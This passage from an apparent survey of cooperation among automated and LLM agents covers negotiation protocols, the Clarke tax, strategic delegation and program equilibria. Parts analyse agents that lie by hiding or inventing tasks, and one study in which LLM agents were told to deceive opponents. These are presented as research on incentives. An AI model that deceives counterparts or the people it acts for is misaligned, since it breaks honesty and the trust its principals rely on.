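Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, doubted that these reverts were fights. Their most striking example comes from March 2013, after the period of the original study. Wikipedia had moved its links between languages to a central database, and a program called Addbot was deleting the old copies. In 20 days, it undid 146,614 edits by other bots, which would look like an enormous conflict to anyone who only counted reverts. Addbot's operator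 had announced the job in advance and obtained approval for it.

Geiger and Halfaker re-examined the reverts between bots. They studied what the reverts meant to the people involved, then used patterns in the bots' edit summaries to sort them by type. They found that the overwhelming majority were routine, productive work, some of it collaborative, though they did not deny that real conflicts occur.

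A count of reverts can cover 13 languages and ten years, and it reliably shows that one bot's work did not last, but not why. If one bot adds a link and another deletes it after the linked page has disappeared, the edit log would look much the same as if the bots' owners had disagreed about whether the link belonged there. Reading the edits in context can separate these cases, but it takes knowledge of how Wikipedia works and relies on the researchers' judgement. Geiger and Halfaker have the better evidence on whether the bots were in conflict.

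Research on human teams distinguishes disagreements about the task from disagreements about the process, and the distinction can also be applied to bot owners. If one owner wants to remove images that lack a proper copyright justification and another wants to keep them, the owners disagree about the task. If both want to remove such images but have different ideas of what a proper justification looks like, they disagree only about the process. In the second case, the owners want the same result, but their bots could still undo each other's edits.

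Wikipedia has rules that help prevent this. On the English edition, a committee has to approve each bot for a specific task, owners must respond to complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions. Because the bots' separate designers answer to a common authority, their record is encouraging for other separate designers who have one, but it is much weaker evidence about those who don't.

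### Different standards of fairness

Designers may also agree that their agents should cooperate but disagree about what result is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two agents choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. They get nothing unless they choose the same one.

| | Second agent chooses Bach | Second agent chooses Stravinsky |
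|---|---|---|
| **First agent chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First agent chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both agents go to the Bach concert, their payoffs are 4 and 1. If both go to Stravinsky, each gets 2. Bach therefore gives the higher sum, while Stravinsky gives more to whoever is worst off. The product of the payoffs is 4 at either concert, but choosing the concert by coin toss gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5. All three standards treat the agents impartially, but each recommends a different choice. If one designer builds an agent to maximize the sum and the other builds one to maximize the lowest payoff, the agents go to different concerts and both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

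The two-car game avoids this problem because it is symmetrical. Tossing a coin for the autobahn maximizes the sum, the product and the minimum of the two cars' average payoffs. The designers still need a coin that both cars can see, but they have no reason to argue about fairness.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately, then paired them in four repeated games. Two, including the prisoner's dilemma, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two, including the concert game, have several, which favour different players. They gave full marks to any outcome that was best by at least one of the standards in use, so no pair lost marks for an unusual idea of fairness.

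When there was one obvious way to cooperate, agents that had never met usually found it. In the other games, agents that followed the same standard did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and those that followed different standards did much worse. Some agents worsened the results by punishing their partners. In a coin-collecting game, one player gains more than the other from the coins they collect together, so a standard that penalises inequality lets the player who gains less take some coins alone as compensation. Agents with a different standard sometimes mistook this for cheating and retaliated.

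The proposed remedy gives each agent a list of acceptable standards instead of one. If the agent notices its partner following a different standard, it picks again from its list, and it punishes only behaviour that a difference in standards can't explain. In the concert game, coordination broke down only when the two lists had no standard in common. Stastny and colleagues compare this to the lists of acceptable deals that Rosenschein and Genesereth's agents submitted, but here the agents have no arbiter and find the overlap by trial and error.

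The remedy relies on strong assumptions. Each agent knows its partner's payoffs exactly, and the designers write the lists and the switching rule by hand. The remedy helps only if the designers' lists overlap.

Flexible agents are also easy to exploit. Suppose the first agent in the concert game accepts either standard, while the second accepts only the one that favours Stravinsky. The first agent will give in and get 2 instead of 4. It is still right to be flexible against a stubborn partner, because the alternative is getting nothing. But if the first agent insisted on Bach and the second were flexible, the first would get 4 and the second only 1. Each designer therefore does best if the other builds the flexible agent, but if both build stubborn ones, neither agent gets anything.

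## Several designers with different aims: agreeing on rules

Designers who want different things can agree on rules for how their agents deal with one another, even though they can't make each other's agents honest or helpful. In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) imagine representatives of several companies meeting to settle such rules, for example for agents that schedule appointments or balance traffic between networks. The representatives compare what each set of rules would do. One set might always reach the highest total gain but sometimes leave a single agent very badly off, while another might keep the agents' gains close together but leave everyone slightly worse off. The representatives choose one set, then build their agents in private.

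The designers have agreed only on a protocol, the public rules under which agents make offers and reach agreements. Each designer still chooses their own agent's strategy, which determines what it offers under those rules. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare the protocol to the rules for moving chess pieces and the strategy to a player's way of choosing a move. The designers can jointly recommend a strategy, but they can't compel anyone to use it. The recommendation will last only if no company gains by departing from it while the others follow it.

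Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this property stability, one of five properties they think the representatives might want. Another is efficiency, by which they mainly mean Pareto optimality, since no company will accept less for its own agent just to raise the total. Simplicity means that the agents need little computation and few messages. Distribution means that the rules work without a central decision maker, which could become a bottleneck or break down. Symmetry means that the rules don't favour an agent for irrelevant reasons, such as who manufactured it. Some of these properties, such as efficiency and stability, can conflict.

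### A good rule that nobody keeps

Suppose the two cars come from rival companies and meet every day. The companies agree that the cars will take turns on the autobahn, so each averages 4 instead of 3. But as with the coin toss, the car due on the beachfront can get 3 instead of 2 by breaking the agreement. A single owner could program both cars to keep the rule, but each of two rival companies gains by programming its car to ignore it. If both do so, both cars take the autobahn and get 3 each. The rule is therefore not stable, although it is efficient, simple, distributed and symmetric.

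Repeated meetings can make the rule stable. Suppose each car responds to a breach by taking the autobahn at every later meeting. A car that breaks the rule gains 1 today but then gets 3 each time instead of alternating between 6 and 2. Keeping the rule is at least as good if the chance of another meeting is always at least one in three. The cars must be able to recognise each other and see which road the other took, and they must not know which meeting will be the last. At a last meeting, the car due on the beachfront has nothing to lose by breaking the rule. Both companies can foresee this, so the threat also fails to deter a breach at the meeting before, and so on back to the first.

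Payment works even if the cars meet only once. If the car on the autobahn pays 2 to the car on the beachfront, each ends up with 4, and a car that left the beachfront would get 3 instead. A fine of more than 1 for taking the autobahn out of turn would also work. Both methods need someone who can collect the money.

### Postmen who swap letters

All of this assumes that each company knows the other car's payoffs. If it doesn't, an agent may gain by lying about what it wants. Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied this problem with two postmen who start at a post office with letters for addresses on a map and must return there at the end. They can carry any number of letters, so only the distance they walk matters. Before setting out, they can swap letters.

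Suppose both agents have letters for a near address, 1 unit away, and a far address, 2 units away in another direction. Alone, each would walk 2 units to the near address and back and 4 to the far one and back, or 6 in all. An agent's saving from a deal is the distance it would have walked alone minus the distance it walks under the deal. The protocol picks the division with the highest product of the two agents' savings, breaking ties at random.

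The agents can reach such a division by bargaining. Both make an offer in each round, and neither may ask for more than it did before. If neither concedes in a round, there is no deal and each delivers its own letters. Zlotkin and Rosenschein had already shown that this procedure has a stable strategy that leads to the highest product.

The agents' letters are private, so the protocol has to rely on what the agents declare. The table gives the savings of the first and second agent when both are honest, and their apparent savings if the first agent hid its letter for the near address.

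| Division | Both honest | First agent hides a letter |
|---|---|---|
| First goes near, second goes far | 4, 2 | 2, 2 |
| First goes far, second goes near | 2, 4 | 0, 4 |
| First delivers everything | 0, 6 | −2, 6 |
| Second delivers everything | 6, 0 | 4, 0 |

If both agents are honest, the top two divisions tie with a product of 8, and each agent saves 3 on average. If the first agent hides a letter, only the top division has a product above zero, so that agent is certain to go to the near address, where it also delivers the hidden letter. It actually saves 4, and the second agent saves 2.

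An agent can also invent a letter. Suppose the first agent claims to have a letter for an address 3 units beyond the near address. The second agent would have to walk 8 units to go there, more than the 6 it would walk alone, so it refuses. The first agent gets the near side of the map, walks 2 units and again saves 4. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call an invented letter a phantom letter if the agent could not produce it on demand, and a decoy if the agent could quickly write it.

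They fix this by changing the kind of deal the protocol allows. In an all-or-nothing deal, one agent delivers everything, and a weighted coin decides which. The product rule sets the odds so that both agents have the same expected saving, based on what they declared. If both are honest, the odds are even and each expects to save 3, as before. If the first agent hides its near letter, its chance of delivering everything falls to one in three. But when the second agent does the round, the first still has to make a separate trip with the hidden letter, so it walks 3⅓ units on average and saves only 2⅔.

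Inventing a letter works out even worse. An agent that claims a longer round gets a bigger share of the work, here a three in four chance of doing it all, and its true saving drops to 1.5. The other agent may also be chosen to deliver the invented letter, and if no such letter exists, it will discover the lie.

The remedy doesn't work on every map. In another of the paper's examples, the first agent's own round has length 6, the second's has length 4 and a joint round has length 7, so honest agents each save 1.5. The first agent then claims a decoy letter for an address that it would pass anyway. Its own round still appears to have length 6, but the joint round appears to have length 9, so cooperation seems to save less. The first agent's chance of having to deliver everything falls from about 64% to 61%, and when it is chosen, it skips the decoy and walks only 7. It saves 1.72 on average,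 while the second agent's saving falls to 0.5. The first agent can find a decoy that may help and can't hurt without knowing the other's addresses, as long as it knows that its own round is the longer one.

Whether an agent gains by lying therefore depends on how the costs of tasks combine. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three classes of domain, each contained in the one before. In a subadditive domain, doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. In a concave domain, adding tasks to a set also never raises its cost by more than adding them to a subset would. In a modular domain, the cost of doing two sets together is exactly the sum of their separate costs minus the cost of the tasks they share.

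| Domain | Example | Lies that can pay if agents divide the tasks | Lies that can pay with all-or-nothing deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Postmen on any map | Hidden, phantom and decoy tasks | Decoy tasks, and phantom tasks if there is no penalty |
| Concave | Database queries, or postmen on a map without loops | Hidden, phantom and decoy tasks | None |
| Modular | Faxes, where the only cost is connecting to each number | Hidden tasks | None |

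The representatives can therefore choose all-or-nothing deals for two agents in a concave domain, knowing that no company will gain by building an agent that lies. In a subadditive domain, the total cost is never higher when one agent does everything than when the work is divided. But cost here means average distance, and a real courier company might object that one van takes longer than two, or that it can't afford to lose the toss several days in a row.

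### The Clarke tax

The postmen share a map, so each can calculate how far the other would have to travel to deliver any set of letters. In many joint decisions, though, only the agent itself knows what an option is worth to it, so it can lie about that value. Voting doesn't solve this problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when three or more results are possible, the only voting rules that voters can't manipulate by misreporting their preferences are those that let one voter decide the result.

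In *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991) proposed that agents replace negotiation with a scheme devised by the economist E. H. Clarke. Each agent declares what every option is worth to it, and the group takes the option with the highest total. An agent whose declaration changed the result then pays a tax equal to the net loss it caused the others.

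Suppose a shared project is worth +30 to one agent, −10 to a second and −15 to a third. The total is +5, so the project goes ahead. Without the first agent, the total would have been −25 and the project would have been dropped. The first agent therefore pays 25 and comes out 5 ahead. Without the second agent the total would have been +15, and without the third it would have been +20, so the project would have gone ahead either way. They pay nothing, but nobody compensates them for their losses of 10 and 15.

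The first agent can't lower its tax by declaring less than 30, because the tax depends only on what the others declare. If it declares less than 25, the project fails and it loses its gain of 5. The second agent could stop the project by declaring −20, but it would then pay a tax of 15, the net loss to the others, to avoid a loss of 10. If the project were worth only 20 to the first agent, exaggerating to get it approved would mean paying a tax of 25. Honesty is what economists call a dominant strategy, meaning that it is each agent's best policy whatever the others do.

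The tax of 25 must leave the group. If the second and third agents shared it equally, each would receive 12.5, and the second could raise its share to 14.5 by declaring −14 instead of −10. The project would still go ahead, with a total of +1, but the tax would rise to 29. Removing the tax from the group leaves the three agents together 20 below where they started, because the project produces a gain of only 5.

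Ephrati and Rosenschein suggested dividing a society of agents into separate voting groups and giving the tax collected from each group to agents outside it. Agents without a common currency could settle the tax by doing work for others later. That requires a record of debts, and Ephrati and Rosenschein left open how to enforce those debts. An agent might keep joining new groups to avoid the work it owes.

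They also pointed out that coalitions can manipulate the tax. In the example, suppose the second and third agents each declare −100. The project fails, and it would still fail if either of them had declared nothing. Since neither changes the result alone, neither pays the tax, even though together they have blocked a worthwhile project. In a follow-up paper, *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents* (1993), they added that the tax gives agents no privacy about their preferences and needs a central agent to count the votes, which conflicts with the aim of distribution.

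### What honest rules cost

Even a cleverer scheme could not eliminate the lost money. In the 1970s, the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that, if agents may have any values at all, no scheme can simultaneously make honesty a dominant strategy, always choose the option with the highest total value for the group, and ensure that payments always add up to zero. The theorem assumes that agents value money in the same way however much of it they have.

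The reason is easiest to see with two agents deciding on a project. The total value of the decision, W, is the sum of their values if the project goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. To make honesty a dominant strategy, the scheme must leave each agent, after payments, with W minus an amount that depends only on what the other agent declared. Together, the agents therefore end up with 2W minus those two amounts. If no money enters or leaves the group, they must also end up with W in total. So W must equal the sum of the two amounts, one of which depends only on the first agent's value and the other only on the second's.

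But W can't be written as a sum of two amounts that each depend on only one agent's value. Suppose the first agent's value is 3. If the second agent's value rises from −2 to 2, W rises from 1 to 5. If the first agent's value is −3 instead, the project fails either way and W stays at 0. In such a sum, the change in the second agent's value would have the same effect in both cases.

A scheme can still return part of the money. *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions* (Guo and Conitzer, 2009) looks for refunds that come as close as possible to balance in the worst case. VCG (Vickrey, Clarke and Groves) is the family of mechanisms that includes the Clarke tax. In a lecture on the paper, Guo used the example of three agents who value an item at 2, 3 and 4. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, 3. If each agent got a third of that back, the agent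 with a value of 3 could increase its refund by bidding a little more. Each agent can instead safely receive a third of the second-highest bid among the *other* agents, because its own bid doesn't affect that amount. The refunds are then 1, ⅔ and ⅔, which reduces the loss from 3 to ⅔.

Another option is to weaken the honesty requirement. The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed that payments can balance if honesty only has to be an agent's best policy on average when it expects the others to be honest. Some agents may then expect to do worse than if they had not taken part. A government can make citizens take part anyway, but a company can usually choose not to enter its agent.

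*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies bargaining in which nobody has to take part. A seller owns one object and a buyer wants it. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only the range and likelihood of the other's values. The two values are independent, every value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can ensure that the object is sold whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, unless an outsider adds money.

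This result covers every possible procedure. For any form of haggling in which each trader uses its best strategy, a broker could ask both traders for their true values, work out how each would have haggled, and carry out the outcome. If a trader could gain by lying to the broker, it could also have gained by haggling differently, so its strategy would not have been the best one. It is therefore enough to consider brokers to whom traders do best by telling the truth, and prove that none can succeed.

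Suppose the seller's and buyer's values for an object are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one simple procedure, each side names a price, and the object sells at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, the seller names two thirds of its value plus 1/4, and the buyer names two thirds of its value plus 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.4 therefore asks for about 0.52, and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48. They fail to trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have suited both.

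The buyer and seller trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least ¼, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure produces a larger average gain without outside money. About 44% of worthwhile trades don't happen, but these are the ones with the least to gain, so only about 16% of the possible benefit is lost. Getting all of it would require an outsider to contribute an average of at least 1/6 per negotiation, which is as much as the average benefit from trading.

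Whether efficient trade is possible depends on the conditions. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 leads them to trade exactly when the buyer values the item more. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped the assumption that an extra unit of money is always worth the same to a trader, and found cases in which efficient trade is possible. They also cite results showing that markets approach full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

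The Green–Laffont theorem doesn't apply to the postmen because it assumes that agents could have any values. The postmen's costs follow from a map that both can see, so an agent can lie only about its letters. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also require less than a dominant strategy, since honesty has to be best only when the other agent is honest too. As a result, their agents need no tax and waste nothing.

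### Are programs rational enough?

These theorems assume rational players whose goals stay fixed and who can't escape the rules. Critics have long objected that people aren't like that. Zlotkin and Rosenschein thought programs fitted the assumptions better. A program is a fixed strategy chosen in advance, whereas a person rarely plans for every possible turn in a negotiation. A program's designer can also write down exactly what it should value.

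It is harder to assume that LLM agents have fixed preferences, because their behaviour can change with the wording of their instructions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues formally that this is a problem for VCG mechanisms, which need each agent to have one set of values. If the prompt determines an LLM agent's preferences, then for any payment scheme there are prompts that make honesty the worse choice. But the mechanism was meant to serve the people behind the agents. Whatever the prompt, a company that wants an item still values it at some amount, and under the rules the company still does best if its agent bids that amount. If the agent bids something else, the problem is the company's control of its agent rather than the rules.

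The same reply applies to the impossibility results. Two agents trained to be honest could avoid Myerson and Satterthwaite's result by naming their true values in the midpoint procedure and trading whenever the buyer's was higher. But if the seller's agent is honest and values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the designer of the buyer's agent does best to have it offer two thirds of its value, which raises the buyer's average gain by a third compared with honesty. The incentive to misstate values therefore remains even if the agents aren't rational, as long as their designers are.

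Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. A stable protocol removes the reason to lie but not the reason to back out later. The postman that loses the toss would rather deliver only its own letters, and the agent that owes 25 would rather keep it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that someone outside the negotiation can enforce the deal once the agents have announced it. That assumption often holds for companies with contracts and courts, but it may fail in an open system that agents can leave before they pay.

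Researchers have begun to test whether LLM agents do what the theory recommends. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that only some models bid truthfully in a sealed-bid VCG auction, even though truthful bidding was a dominant strategy. Human bidders also depart from the theory, more in some kinds of auction than in others. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports that LLM bidders' departures follow the same order across kinds of auction.

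How the rules are presented may explain part of this. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) compares two auctions that produce the same winner and price when everyone bids sensibly. In one, the agents submit sealed bids and the winner pays the second-highest bid. In the other, the price rises step by step and each agent decides whether to stay in, until only one is left. The researchers also varied how they described the rules to the agents, and conclude that simple interfaces steer LLM agents' behaviour.

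Suppose an item is worth 5 to an agent. When the rising price reaches 3, leaving gains the agent nothing and staying until 5 can't make it lose anything, so it should clearly stay. With sealed bids, an honest bid of 5 might win nothing, while an inflated bid of 7 might win the item for 1. To see that honesty is still best, the agent has to compare the two bids against every possible rival bid. Mechanisms like the rising price are called obviously strategy-proof, and *The Deterministic Horizon* recommends them for LLM agents. A designer who understands the sealed-bid rule can more simply have ordinary code bid the item's value, without asking the language model.

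Some experiments also let the agents choose the rules. *CoopEval* (2026) puts LLM agents into games like the prisoner's dilemma and offers them ways to support cooperation, including repeated play, reputations that follow an agent to new partners, contracts, and mediators that announce in advance how they would act for anyone who delegates to them. Each agent drafts a contract or mediator, and the group then votes on which to adopt. Repeated play doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two cars that meet every day might take turns, but both taking the autobahn every day is also an equilibrium. Some forms of contract, by contrast, leave only the outcomes with the highest total payoff as equilibria, although those outcomes may divide the total very unequally.

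## Why a designer may build an agent that does not share the designer's goal

A company that builds an agent to deal with other companies' agents may do better by giving it a goal different from the company's own, because rivals respond to the kind of agent they face. If an unusually aggressive agent makes rivals back down, the company may gain more from that than it loses when the agent is too aggressive. Economists call the deliberate choice of such agents strategic delegation.

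*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces the idea to Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that a player can do better by making a commitment. One way to commit is to hand the decision to an agent with an irreversible instruction. John Vickers applied the idea to competing firms in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd worked out what incentives the owners would give their managers in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987).

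### Two firms and their agents

Suppose two firms make the same product and each lets an agent set its output. The margin on each unit, its price minus its cost, is 30 minus the firms' total output. If the first firm produces q₁ and the second q₂, the first firm's profit is q₁ × (30 − q₁ − q₂). The two numbers in this product always add up to 30 − q₂, so the product is largest when they are equal. A profit-maximising agent therefore produces

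q₁ = 15 − q₂/2

This is the agent's reaction function, which gives its best output for any output of its rival. The second agent has the same reaction function, and each agent's output is the best response to the other's only if both produce 10. Each firm then earns 100.

Now suppose the first designer makes its agent value every unit at 6 more than it is worth to the firm. The agent maximises q₁ × (36 − q₁ − q₂), so its reaction function becomes q₁ = 18 − q₂/2. The second agent's reaction function stays the same, but the outputs that satisfy both functions are now 14 for the first agent and 8 for the second.

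| Who adds the bonus of 6 | Outputs | Margin | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither designer | 10, 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the first | 14, 8 | 8 | 112 | 64 |
| Both | 12, 12 | 6 | 72 | 72 |

The extra output raises the first firm's profit only because the second agent responds by cutting its own output to 8. If the second firm still produced 10, an output of 14 would lower the margin to 6 and the first firm's profit to 84. In the terms of Sourbut and colleagues, the designer has increased its profit by reducing its agent's individual alignment.

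The second designer can also add a bonus. If the rival has no bonus, a firm earns 112 with one and 100 without. If the rival has a bonus, the firm earns 72 with one and 64 without. Both designers therefore add the bonus, and each ends up with 72 instead of the 100 they would earn if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma between the designers, even though each agent does exactly what its designer built it to do. Letting the designers choose bonuses of any size doesn't help, because the best reply to a bonus of 6 is also 6.

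Customers benefit from the designers' dilemma. They buy 24 units instead of 20 and pay 4 less for each. Consumer surplus rises by 88, while the firms' combined profit falls by 56.

In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners pay their managers according to a weighted mixture of profit and sales revenue. A manager whose pay puts a 20% weight on revenue ignores a fifth of the production costs, so if each unit costs 30 to make, this has the same effect as a bonus of 6 per unit. The weight on revenue falls to zero as the number of firms grows, and a monopolist has no reason to use one because it has no rival to influence.

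### What rivals must know

If the second agent doesn't know about the bonus, it expects the first agent to produce 10 and produces 10 itself. The first firm then earns 84, less than it would with an honest agent. The rival must also believe that the bonus will stay. Once the second agent has cut its output to 8, the first designer could secretly remove the bonus, have its agent produce 11 and earn 121 instead of 112. A rival that suspects this has no reason to cut its output.

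Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that secret contracts cannot serve as commitments under two standard conditions: the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of getting an agent to do its job. When these conditions fail, secret contracts can sometimes serve as commitments. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also described cases in which unobserved delegation helps, depending partly on whether the game may be repeated and how likely others are to observe the arrangement.

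If the second designer fixes its agent's output at 10 whatever the rival does, the first designer gains nothing from a bonus. Fershtman and Judd considered contracts that fix output this way but thought them unattractive when demand is uncertain, because the owner wants a manager who can respond to conditions the owner doesn't see.

Agents that learn from experience may not need to see each other's goals. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, studied users who tell their software agents what production costs and leave them to compete repeatedly. The agents use regret-minimising algorithms, which over time do about as well as always taking the best single action would have done. One example is the same two-firm game in different units. After conversion, honest users earn 100 each, and a user who alone understates its costs can earn 112.5. In the equilibrium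 where both understate their costs, each earns 72. The rival's agent never sees the false figure and only has to adapt to the high output.

Learning also changes which auctions reward honesty. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders normally do best to bid honestly. Kolumbus and Nisan found that when learning agents do the bidding, users gain by misreporting their values to their own agents in these auctions, but do best to report them honestly in auctions where winners pay their own bids.

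A user may also mislead an agent simply because it plays badly. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) takes the other agents' rules as fixed and compares the user's payoff after an honest description with the highest payoff the user could get from any description. The difference is what the user can gain by lying. Suppose an agent always bids the value its user reports, the item is worth 8 to the user, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. If winners pay their own bids, an honest report gains nothing, since the user pays 8 for something worth 8. A report of 4 wins 40% of the time and each win gains 4, for an average gain of 1.6. A better agent would lower the bid itself, so its user would have no reason to lie.

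### When agents compete on price

The distortion reverses if agents set prices instead of outputs. Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products that cost nothing to make, and each firm's unit sales equal 33 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. A profit-maximising agent charges 16.5 plus a quarter of its rival's price. If both firms use such agents, both charge 22 and each earns 484.

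Here a designer gains by penalizing its own agent for each sale. If the first designer sets a penalty of 3 per sale, its agent raises its price to 23.6, and the second agent responds by raising its own to 22.4. The first firm earns about 486 and the second about 502. If both designers add the penalty, both agents charge 24 and each firm earns 504.

The reversal comes from the rival's reaction. An agent that expects its rival to produce more does best to produce less, but an agent that expects its rival to charge more does best to charge more too. Designers who compete on price therefore both gain from making their agents compete less aggressively, and their customers pay higher prices. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that delegation makes outcomes more competitive when firms compete on quantity and more collusive when they compete on price. Prices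 can rise this way without the designers talking to each other, which matters for pricing algorithms in real markets.

### Contracts that everyone can see

A public commitment can reassure a rival as well as make it back down. In the game where agents set outputs, the two firms would earn the most together by producing 7.5 each, which would give each a profit of 112.5. Ordinary profit-maximising agents would not keep to this, because either could earn about 127 by raising only its own output to 11.25.

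Suppose each designer instead publicly tells its agent to maximise profit up to 112.5 and to give no weight to any profit above that. Two such agents can produce 7.5 each, which earns each firm 112.5, so neither has a reason to produce more. Neither designer can gain by installing a different agent. If the other firm still reaches 112.5, the designer's own firm can earn at most 112.5, because the two firms' combined profit cannot exceed 225. If the other firm can't reach 112.5, its agent simply maximises profit, and no output earns more than 112.5 against a profit-maximising agent.

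These simple instructions don't guarantee success, since the agents could also settle on 10 each. But Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved in *Observable Contracts* that when contracts are common knowledge, any Pareto optimal outcome can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only equilibrium that doesn't rest on threats nobody would carry out.

The result is Pareto optimal only for the players. In this example, their customers would pay a margin of 15 instead of 10. The contracts must also stay in force. Representatives like those Zlotkin and Rosenschein imagined could agree on such contracts, but each company would need a way to check what its rivals had told their agents.

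### Programs that read each other's code

Software can make a commitment visible more directly. In 2004, Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium for games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before it acts. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

This could replace the arbiter that the two cars needed for their coin toss. Suppose both companies install the same program. If the other car's program is identical, the car follows a public coin toss that decides which of the two takes the autobahn. Otherwise, it takes the autobahn. Each company's expected payoff is then 4. If one company installs a different program, the other company's car takes the autobahn, and the company that switched gets at most 3. The car that loses the toss still takes the beachfront, because its company chose the program before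 the toss.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves back to a 1984 paper. Their weakness is that they require an exact match. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

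A more tolerant program is DupocBot, described in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). It defects in the prisoner's dilemma unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

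The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If a short enough proof of it existed, each copy would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this implication, so by a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, it can prove that both copies cooperate.

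Programs can also simulate each other, but two programs that each simulate the other before deciding would run forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability and otherwise simulating its opponent. If the probability is 5%, a chain of simulations between two copies ends after 20 steps on average. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

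All these methods assume that the code a company shows is the code it runs. Code written by a stranger is also hard to read. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs in an open tournament in 2013 ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

### Language models as readers

Language models can now do some of this reading. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly about 84% of the time even after the researchers had replaced every meaningful name in the code.

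They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each agent rewrote its program after seeing its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some agents to deceive their opponents where this would help, but these agents did not do much better than their opponents. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when the agents could rely on past play. In a repeated game, reciprocity can support cooperation without the programs reading each other's code, so the experiment is only weak evidence that agents can find program equilibria.

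Glass had each player submit a strategy in plain language instead of code. One player, the dictator, either split 60 equally with the other or kept it all. A language model read both strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy required. In a tournament of nine strategies, the winner shared with exactly those that would share with it, and scored 59.1. A strategy that always shared scored 48.1, and one that always took everything came last with 40.4. A designer who cares only about its own score should therefore not submit the purely selfish strategy to this tournament.

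Other models agreed with almost all of the judge's decisions, but the set-up favours cooperation. Glass assumes that extra money matters less the more a player has, so a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. The judge also carries out each strategy as written, so a player can't promise to share and then take everything. Real agents that read each other's prompts couldn't be sure that those prompts would be followed. Even in this tournament, everybody taking everything is a Nash equilibrium.

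Agents will often know only part of each other's design. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each program probabilities for what its opponent's program might be, instead of showing it that program. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could support and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs spread.

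### Safe Pareto improvements

Visible commitments can support many agreements, and the players may disagree about which to choose. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can drive straight or swerve. Each does best by driving straight while the other swerves. If each is confident that the other will swerve, neither will accept a compromise.

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced a way around this called a safe Pareto improvement. It is a change to the game that leaves every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) explains that their work focused on principals who have their delegates play a game with altered payoffs. The delegates would pursue goals that differ from their principals', but in a way that benefits all the principals.

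Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, so the second would normally never do it. The players first commit to doing what the table prescribes, and then each announces "dare" or "swerve" instead of acting directly.

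| Announcements | Payoffs in the original game | New payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both really dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second concedes and the first pays it 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second concedes and the first pays it 5 |
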